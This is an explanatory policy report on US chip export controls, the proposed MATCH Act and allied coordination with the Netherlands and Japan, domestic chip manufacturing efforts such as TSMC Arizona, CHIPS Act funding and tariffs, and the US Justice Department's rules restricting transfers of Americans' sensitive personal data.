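A chip factory builds each chip in dozens of layers. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer, a second prints a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, a third etches away material along that pattern, and a fourth inspects the result. The printing step is called lithography. ASML makes most of the world's lithography machines, and Nikon and Canon of Japan make nearly all the rest. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching, and the American firm KLA leads in inspection.

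The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide an angle of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers and shine the light through a film of water, a technique called immersion that raises NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and typically have an NA of 0.33. If k is 0.3, the immersion machine can print lines as narrow as about 43 nanometers, and the EUV machine about 12.

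A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by printing half the lines in one exposure and the other half between them in a second. Each extra exposure adds machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders estimate that about 40 percent of these chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent. At that rate, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of good chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their designs any further with the tools they have.

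### How American rules reach a Dutch machine

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. American law traditionally applied to an ASML machine bound for China only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of its value. The first EUV machine that ASML sold to a Chinese customer fell below that threshold. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against new equipment controls, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and that the Dutch were shown an American intelligence assessment. The export license lapsed in 2019, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

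The foreign direct product rule gives the United States broader jurisdiction. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment produced with American technology, and to equipment containing chips that could not be made without such technology. The second part covers almost any modern machine. For example, an ASML scanner contains many chips made in factories that used American tools, so BIS can treat the scanner as subject to the Export Administration Regulations. But BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, so it has hardly used this jurisdiction against the two countries that matter most.

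BIS has good reasons to be cautious with ASML. Its main threat against a foreign company is to cut off American parts and technology. Carrying out that threat against ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, would soon hurt TSMC, Intel and Nvidia. ASML might also replace its American parts, as foreign satellite makers did after 1998. And Dutch officials can check what ASML ships much more easily than BIS can.

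Coordinating export controls with allies is slow. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022, and reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in late January 2023. Japan's rules took effect on July 23, nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules took effect on September 1, almost 11 months after. Most of the delay came after the governments had agreed, while officials drafted the rules.

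The second round also took almost 11 months. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over two slightly older ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and the Dutch government took over their licensing in September 2024. In the meantime ASML needed American licenses for some sales, so the delay did less damage than in 2023.

US allies still have not matched the American limits on servicing chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are barred from servicing tools in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can service even tools they can no longer sell there. American toolmakers therefore complain that the controls give business to their competitors.

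A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. These figures show how much equipment China could still buy, but they combine American and allied sales, so they do not measure how much business allied suppliers took from American ones.

### The MATCH Act

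The MATCH Act would set a deadline for closing these gaps. It covers two groups of exports. The first is "chokepoint" equipment, which China cannot produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. DUV immersion machines are the main example, and the controls on them would apply throughout China. The second is almost any equipment for China's advanced chip factories and for certain companies, including SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

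The bill names whole companies because lawmakers worry that these companies will buy tools for older plants and move them to advanced ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) exempts foreign companies' existing factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

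The United States would first negotiate with allied supplier countries. If one did not adopt equivalent controls in time, Commerce would have to impose American controls on that country's companies. The House version would let Commerce claim jurisdiction over any machine that has any controlled American content or contains chips presumably made with American technology. Commerce could lift the controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened them.

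The House and Senate versions of the defense bill set different deadlines. The table is based on the assumption that Trump signs the bill on December 18, 2026, the same date as last year.

| | Senate version | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for negotiation | 150 days, to May 17, 2027 | 240 days, to August 15, 2027 |
| Latest date with an extension | August 15, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
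| What triggers American controls | A finding that diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would harm security | The lack of a certification that all allied suppliers have matched the controls |
| Servicing at covered plants | License needed, with a policy of denial | License needed, apparently with a presumption of denial |

At their earlier pace, the Dutch would need almost 11 months to match the American rules. They would miss the Senate's deadline even with the extension, and narrowly miss the House's. But they already have a licensing system for DUV machines, so they could probably move faster if they wanted to.

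ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance, but the difference in triggers could matter. Under the Senate version, an administration could apparently avoid a dispute with the Dutch by declining to find that diplomacy was exhausted. ChinaTalk also describes the controls as almost impossible to change once enacted, but the House version expires after five years.

The servicing provision changed late in the negotiations. Eastland reports that the bill would have barred ASML and others from servicing restricted tools already in China, but that they will now need American permission. The earlier versions already provided for licenses, but the Senate's policy of denial made the license requirement a ban in practice. The concession is therefore probably a change in how Commerce would treat applications. If Commerce reviews them case by case, it could let ASML repair a scanner that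 makes car chips but not one that makes Huawei's AI processors.

The House version defines servicing to include remote software updates, calibration, training and advice on maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories for this work. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that without servicing, the share of working chips would decline within 12 to 18 months, while ChinaTalk cites experts who think the tools could be unusable within a year.

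The factories would probably not stop, according to ChinaTalk. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacement light sources for the scanners, though other parts would be harder for China to replace. A pseudonymous lithography specialist in Hindustan Times warns that the machines would probably pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could take them apart and study their data. The United States would give up some of its ability to monitor these factories in exchange for a disruption of uncertain length.

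### ASML, Tokyo Electron and their governments

China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Tokyo Electron is more exposed, with about 40 percent of its sales from China in the year to March 2025.

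ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened service revenue at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or roughly 3 to 4 percent of ASML's revenue, so Dassen's figure presumably also includes lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

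The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November that his government's focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* reports that Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the restrictions went much too far. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). The government prefers to decide on exports case by case and says national governments should make such decisions.

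Japan adopted its 2023 controls without naming China and said they were not aimed at any one country. It has much to lose from a dispute with China. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly threatened retaliation if Japan tightened its equipment controls, and Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that it could lose access to critical minerals.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Amuse on X argues that a fixed legal standard would weaken Trump in such talks. For example, Jetten might offer to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at a few important Chinese factories in return for leniency toward older ones. Even if Trump liked the offer, he could be unable to accept it because the Dutch controls would not be equivalent to the American ones.

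Supporters of the bill can make the strong argument that the allies have had four years to negotiate without a deadline and still permit servicing. But the threat works only if the Dutch expect Trump to carry it out. Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, he will ask the administration not to enforce it, and Trump has already declined to enforce the TikTok law. Trump's officials have given Congress technical comments on the MATCH Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

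### Stockpiling

Slow negotiations give Chinese companies time to buy equipment before controls take effect. Chinese customs recorded almost $40 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in 2023, 14 percent more than in 2022. The Dutch rules took effect that September, but ASML already had licenses to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of the year. In December, China imported about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography equipment, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

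China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion.

Not all of this was a rush to beat the controls. ASML said in 2023 that it was filling old Chinese orders it had been too busy to deliver. China was also building many factories for ordinary chips. The December 2023 figure is better evidence of stockpiling because the surge came just before a known deadline.

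A stockpile of equipment lasts longer than a stockpile of AI chips. An H100 loses much of its value within a few years as better chips appear, but a factory can use a scanner for decades if it can get parts and repairs. The servicing provision is therefore very important, because it can affect machines that China already has, which a sales ban in 2027 cannot.

The MATCH Act would also give Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment before controls begin. Lawmakers introduced it in April 2026, and its controls on allied companies could begin 13 to 18 months later if it is signed on the assumed date. Under the House version, Commerce could extend the deadline only after certifying that the delay served American security despite possible stockpiling, and reporting what it had done to prevent stockpiling. There is little sign so far of a new rush to buy from ASML, whose share of revenue from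 China fell to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

Chinese factories also make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. A ban on new DUV machines would keep them from expanding that production, and foreign buyers would pay part of the cost. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to exempt equipment for these older chips. But older machines can also make advanced chips with repeated exposures, so Commerce would have to know how each factory used them.

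### China's retaliation with minerals

China has answered several rounds of controls by restricting minerals that other countries need. On July 3, 2023, three days after the Dutch published their equipment rules, it announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, which go into specialized chips, infrared lenses and optical fiber. It announced similar controls on graphite three days after the American rules of October 17, 2023. On December 3, 2024, one day after BIS released its next equipment rule, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

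These measures were costly but did not make Washington reverse course. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, a tiny share of the economy.

Restrictions on rare earths had a much greater effect. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers cannot easily replace. On April 4, 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets.

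The United States then began trading away technology controls. In July, it withdrew its restrictions on Synopsys and other makers of chip design software after China agreed to speed up rare earth licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were part of the magnet agreement. The administration had other reasons to allow those sales, including Nvidia's lobbying, so the shortage may not fully explain that decision.

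In October 2025 China went further and claimed control over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, effectively its own version of the foreign direct product rule. In the trade truce at the end of that month, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year to get China to suspend this measure.

American allies have faced the same pressure. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. European and Japanese carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control of the company.

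The current truce runs through January 10, 2027, about three weeks after Trump might sign the MATCH Act. China could respond by letting the truce expire, long before the American controls on ASML took effect. According to IO+, decrees that China adopted in 2026 also threaten severe penalties for any foreign company that breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions. If ASML refused to repair a scanner in Shanghai because Commerce had denied it a license, China could punish it for obeying American law.

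## Expanding chip production in the United States

American companies design the AI chips that the US government is trying to keep from China, but factories in Taiwan, about 160 km off the Chinese coast, make most of them, using memory from South Korea. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore cut off American companies such as Microsoft from the same chips that export controls deny to Chinese companies such as Tencent. The US government has subsidized American factories, threatened tariffs on imported chips and bought a stake in Intel, but new factories take years to open regardless of policy.

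### From design to server

Once Nvidia or AMD has designed a chip, TSMC prints it on silicon wafers in a factory called a fab. TSMC labels each generation of its technology in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use the 4-nanometer generation, and its newer Vera Rubin chips use the 3-nanometer one.

In a step called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a layer of fine wiring so they can exchange data quickly. Companies such as Foxconn then build the packaged chips into servers.

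| Step | In the United States in 2026 | Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most of it | Little |
| Fabrication | One TSMC fab at 4 nanometers; Intel's fabs, mostly for its own processors | Taiwan makes most AI processors, and all of TSMC's at 3 nanometers and below |
| High-bandwidth memory | Almost none | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of it; the American firm Micron makes its own mainly in Asia |
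| Advanced packaging | Intel's plant in New Mexico; none by TSMC | Taiwan packages nearly all Nvidia and AMD AI chips |
| Server assembly | Some, including new plants in Texas | Taiwanese companies do most of it, in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere |

Fabrication may no longer be the weakest step. A Blackwell B200 contains two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimeters each, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 63 of them. If two-thirds of them work, a wafer yields about 21 B200s, so a million B200s need about 48,000 wafers. TSMC planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month, enough to make the silicon for a million B200s in about two and a half months if the fab made nothing else.

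AMD has shipped millions of server processors from TSMC's Arizona site, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made there, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed Intel's EMIB, a competing packaging technology, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

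### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix in May 2020 and began building it in 2021. By December 2022, when the first machines arrived, it had started a second fab and raised the budget to $40 billion. TSMC (2022) scheduled 4-nanometer production for 2024 and 3-nanometer production for 2026.

TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. TSMC started building a comparable fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and had it in production by the spring of 2020, a little over two years later. Wei said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona required a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

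The second fab has slipped further. TSMC postponed it to 2028, then in January 2026 moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* gives the current target as the third quarter of 2027. Strong demand can therefore speed up a fab by several months, but this one is still about a year behind its original schedule.

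| Generation | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nanometers | 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 3 nanometers | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| 2 nanometers | Fourth quarter of 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) |

TSMC's Arizona plants will probably remain behind its plants in Taiwan. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest generation of chips because production engineers have to work closely with the research staff there. TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years.

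Domestic packaging will take longer. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American company that plans to package TSMC's chips nearby, broke ground in October 2025 and expected to start production in early 2028. If Amkor meets that date, Arizona will have taken almost eight years to get from announcement to locally packaged chips, and the memory in those packages may still come from South Korea.

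The share of working chips from TSMC's Arizona fab is comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix, but the chips cost more. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that her company pays between 5 and 20 percent more for chips from Arizona. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. It can afford this, with a margin of 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though the Arizona subsidiary's own profits have been erratic. They fell 99 percent in the third quarter of 2025, to $1.3 million, as the second fab added to its costs (Taiwan News).

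### Workers, machines, memory and electricity

In July 2023 TSMC postponed the first fab to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install its equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. TSMC beat the revised date by a few months. American immigration policy makes bringing in foreign technicians risky. In September 2025 immigration agents detained more than 300 South Koreans who were helping to build a battery plant in Georgia. Taiwan is still negotiating with Washington over a special visa for its companies' staff.

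To speed up permitting, Congress exempted many subsidized chip projects from federal environmental review in October 2024. By then TSMC's first Arizona fab was nearly ready to start production, and the exemption did not apply to state and local permits.

After a building is finished, the manufacturer still has to install and adjust hundreds of machines. That took about two years at the first Arizona fab but should take less than one at the second, where machines started arriving in the autumn of 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines will reach the third fab in September 2027. That fab would start production by the summer of 2028 if installation goes as fast as at the second, or in the autumn of 2029 if it takes as long as at the first.

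A new generation of chips takes longer. Wei estimates that developing the technology, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years, so a president who ordered a new generation of American chips on his first day would probably leave office before volume production began.

Memory is also scarce. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, a sign of how much buyers will pay. Micron did not expect its first new fab in Idaho to start producing wafers until 2027, and SK Hynix planned to open a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028.

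For now, the United States needs South Korea to make more memory chips, but the US Trade Representative has objected to the expansion. A November 2026 report from that office said South Korea's expansion of memory production contributed to "a potential overcapacity crisis" and proposed tariffs on Korean goods, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion*. The proposal exempted the chips themselves. A glut is possible once the new Korean fabs open, but buyers faced a shortage in 2026.

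Chips are useful only if there is enough electricity to run them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and cooling and other losses might add 20 percent. A million chips would need almost 2.2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Utilities can wait years for gas turbines and large transformers. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, held an auction in December 2025 for power supplies in 2027 and 2028. The auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what PJM needed for reliability.

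Another fab in Arizona will not add working AI capacity if power is the bottleneck. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company might end up with chips it could not plug in. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

### Grants, tax credits and the stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, set aside $39 billion for chip factories and created a 25 percent tax credit for building and equipping them. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding and up to $5 billion in loans. It completed the award in November 2024, 27 months after the act became law and in the same quarter that TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production.

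The money probably had more influence on what TSMC did next. When Commerce announced the preliminary award in April 2024, TSMC added a third fab and raised its planned investment from $40 billion to $65 billion. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, without a new grant either time.

The tax credit is worth more to TSMC than its grant. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in July 2025, so $100 billion of eligible spending would now earn a company $35 billion. To qualify, a company has to begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth phase in Arizona on December 4, with Trump attending, and the deadline may have influenced the timing.

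In August 2025 the Trump administration used CHIPS Act money to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants and to share in Intel's profits from the subsidized projects.

The purchase therefore gave Intel money sooner and with fewer conditions, but Washington had already promised most of that money, and the purchase did not create a fab. Intel announced a site in Ohio in January 2022, with production due in 2025, and by early 2025 had postponed it to 2030 or 2031. Its Arizona fabs make advanced processors, but it has struggled to win large outside customers. Wei competes with Intel, but Intel's delays support his argument that government money is welcome but cannot replace technology,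 manufacturing skill and customers' trust.

Intel may be more useful for packaging, the most obvious gap in American production of Nvidia's chips. It already has a packaging plant in New Mexico.

### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The 25 percent chip tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 under Section 232 covers only processors within certain ranges of performance and memory speed, and it has seven exemptions, including one for American data centers (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). A Commerce Department review that would help decide whether to keep the data center exemption was due on July 1, but the department had not published it by late August.

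The administration has threatened much broader duties. *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that in August it was considering tariffs that would cover servers and consumer electronics. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariff and that others should expect one (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

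Taiwan had already negotiated protection from such a tariff. Under a January 2026 agreement, a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import chips free of any Section 232 chip tariff, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity afterward. If TSMC were building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free. Beyond the quota, the rate cannot exceed 15 percent. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, confirmed in late November that Washington had still not announced the broader tariff, according to 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

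In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to support another $250 billion with credit guarantees. It is unclear how much of this is new. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the agreement for TSMC's July expansion, which brought its American total to $265 billion and 12 facilities. Wei cited demand from American customers and declined to give a firm schedule. When asked whether a possible $22.6 billion fab in Texas would count toward the pledge, Cheng said companies plan their own investments.

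The main objection to a broad chip tariff is that it would tax the data centers the same government wants built. A 25 percent tariff on complete servers would add $1.5 billion to the cost of a $10 billion data center with $6 billion of imported servers, while a competitor building in Norway would pay nothing extra. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that ending the data center exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members include Amazon and Google, which would pay much of the tariff, so the estimate may be high.

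But the objection does not depend on that estimate. A tariff can shift orders to American factories only if those factories can fill them, and they cannot yet make a complete Nvidia AI chip. Until at least 2028, a data center company would mostly have to pay the tariff or build less. The tariff is easier to defend as a threat, since TSMC can avoid it by building in Arizona. The administration seems to accept the objection. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*, the new duties it proposed on November 25 for 14 economies leave out servers, chips and most chipmaking equipment, except for an additional tariff of up to 10 percent on technology from China.

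### The GAIN AI Act

If the supply of chips cannot grow quickly, the government can still influence who gets them first. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks attached to the Senate's defense bill in 2025, was meant to do this. Before selling advanced AI chips to China or another country under an arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders and was not giving the foreign buyer a better price.

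Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all needed more chips, supported the bill. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. David Sacks at the White House also opposed it.

The Senate included the measure in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the House version did not contain it. On December 3, Jensen Huang met Trump and Republican senators and told reporters that the measure would be worse for the country than the AI Diffusion Rule. Negotiators released the final defense bill without the measure on December 7. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

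A year later, Huang told a Senate hearing that the most powerful chips should go to American companies. Eastland reports that Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill". Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

The evidence in 2025 did not show that Chinese buyers were taking chips from American buyers. Cloud companies were renting out every H100 and H200 they had, but Nvidia said it could still fill new orders for both. Nvidia had an interest in saying so. However, it was selling very few AI chips to China that autumn because Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H20, and exports that small could not have caused much of the American shortage.

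The risk that chip sales to China would delay American orders became more serious once the H200 was on offer. An H200 uses 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses 192, so the memory in a million H200s could equip about 730,000 B200s. Both chips also draw on the same supply of TSMC 4-nanometer wafers and the same packaging lines. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China, American buyers might well have waited longer. Few have shipped, so any effect so far is probably small.

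BIS included part of Banks's idea in the certifications required by its January 2026 rule, but the rule does not give American buyers the right to buy the chips first. During a shortage, such a right could amount to an export ban, because some American company would nearly always want the chips. It could also let Amazon or Microsoft order chips partly to keep them from Alibaba, their competitor in cloud computing.

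## Rules on data: foreign transfers, tampering and supply

Officials who talk about "securing data" may mean keeping Americans' personal records from rival governments, protecting training data from tampering, or getting American developers enough good data to train models. The binding rules deal almost entirely with personal records, which are more useful for spying than for developing AI.

### Why Washington restricts personal data

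Until recently, data brokers could legally sell location data from Americans' phones to a Chinese buyer. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes groups of journalists who obtained such data from brokers. One group used 3.6 billion location points to work out where tens of thousands of national security and military officials lived and worked. Another tracked up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, which reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. A foreign intelligence service could use the same data to learn when guards change shifts or which officers visit casinos.

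The Data Security Program has restricted this trade since April 8, 2025. The Department of Justice calls the restrictions "effectively export controls" on its *Data Security* page. Their legal basis is IEEPA, but the Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs under that act probably does not threaten them.

The program cannot recover data China already has. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four Chinese military officers with stealing records on about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. But location data goes out of date quickly, so restricting new transfers can still make it harder for China to track people's recent movements.

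### How the Data Security Program works

The program applies when an American company gives certain foreign parties access to enough sensitive data through certain kinds of deals. The "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, a shorter list than the one for AI chip restrictions.

A "covered person" is usually a company based in one of those countries, a foreign company at least half owned by such companies or governments, or a foreigner who works for one of these companies or governments or lives mainly in one of those countries. The Justice Department can designate others by name. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio normally counts as an American under the program.

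The volume thresholds, as L&E Global's *USA* lists them, are lowest for the data that is hardest to change or disguise.

| Type of data | The program applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as the proteins in a person's blood | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
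| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rules cover some data about the government, such as location data from listed sensitive sites, in any amount. They also cover anonymized and encrypted data, according to Occidental College's notice *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*. This is sensible for location records, since the owner of a phone that spends every night at the same house is easy to identify even if the data doesn't include a name.

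The program prohibits "data brokerage", which includes selling or licensing data to a covered person who did not collect it directly from the people concerned. It also prohibits any covered deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genomic or similar data.

For other kinds of data, contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are restricted but not banned. An American hospital can hire a Chinese IT company that would have access to its patient records if the hospital meets federal security requirements meant to keep the company from reading the records. The hospital must also commission audits and keep records.

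### An example with health records

Suppose an Ohio company has the health records of 12,000 Americans and wants to license them to a developer training a diagnostic model. That number is above the threshold, and licensing the records is data brokerage, so how the rules treat the deal depends on who the developer is.

| Developer | Result under the Data Security Program |
|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai | Prohibited |
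| A Singapore company, 60 percent owned by a Chinese company | Prohibited |
| A Japanese company, 30 percent owned by a Chinese company | Allowed if the contract forbids passing the data on to covered persons |
| A California subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company | Allowed, unless the purpose is to get the data to the parent |

In the Japanese case, the Ohio company must report any known or suspected violation of the contract within 14 days. The rules treat the California subsidiary differently because any company organized only under American law counts as American, whoever owns it, unless the Justice Department designates it.

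The Ohio company cannot avoid the threshold by selling the Shanghai developer 9,000 records in March and 3,000 in September. The legal text on CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205* page combines deals made over 12 months, but only those between the same two parties. Ten unrelated American companies could each sell the developer records on 9,000 different patients, 90,000 in total, without any reaching the threshold. It would be illegal if they planned this together to evade the rule.

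The California subsidiary could train its model on the records but might not be able to let its parent use it. The Department of Justice gives the example of a chatbot trained on Americans' health data that can reproduce the data when prompted. A Chinese company's American subsidiary breaks the rule by licensing that chatbot to its parent if the subsidiary knew or should have known that the chatbot could do this. Developers can test whether a model reproduces its training data, but they cannot easily prove that it never will.

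A second law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, would probably stop all four sales if the Ohio company had bought the records from hospitals and the records identified the patients. The act forbids data brokers to transfer identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It has no volume threshold, and a 20 percent stake counts as control. But it covers only companies that sell data they did not collect from the people themselves, so it does not apply to a hospital selling its own patients' records.

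### Enforcement and costs

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the 2024 law and has started with warnings. Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026) reports that the commission sent warning letters to 13 companies on February 9, 2026, about 20 months after the law took effect. The companies had offered products that showed whether someone was in the armed forces. The commission reminded them that each violation could cost up to $53,088, but did not accuse them of breaking the law.

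The Justice Department gave companies an informal grace period until July 8, 2025, and its audit requirements began that October. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule*. A deliberate violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

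Private lawsuits may worry companies more. The program does not let individuals sue, but since September 2025 plaintiffs' lawyers have used it to support claims under wiretapping laws. A company can often defend itself by showing that visitors to its website agreed to tracking. The lawyers argue that visitors cannot legally consent to sharing that violates the program, but it is unclear whether courts will accept this. Some of the wiretapping laws allow damages of $10,000 or more per person, so a case involving 100,000 visitors could in theory cost a company $1 billion.

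The Justice Department estimated that the program would cost the economy about $459 million a year. Much of that would go toward finding out what data companies have and who can see it. CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, complained that the proposed definitions of "access" and "covered data transactions", taken together, were too broad.

The program extends well beyond the defense industry, to clothing companies for example. According to National Law Review's *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor*, the data it covers can include purchase histories, store-finder locations and possibly the body scans used for virtual fittings. An exemption lets a retailer send an American customer's address to China to deliver a dress, but it does not cover using the address for marketing.

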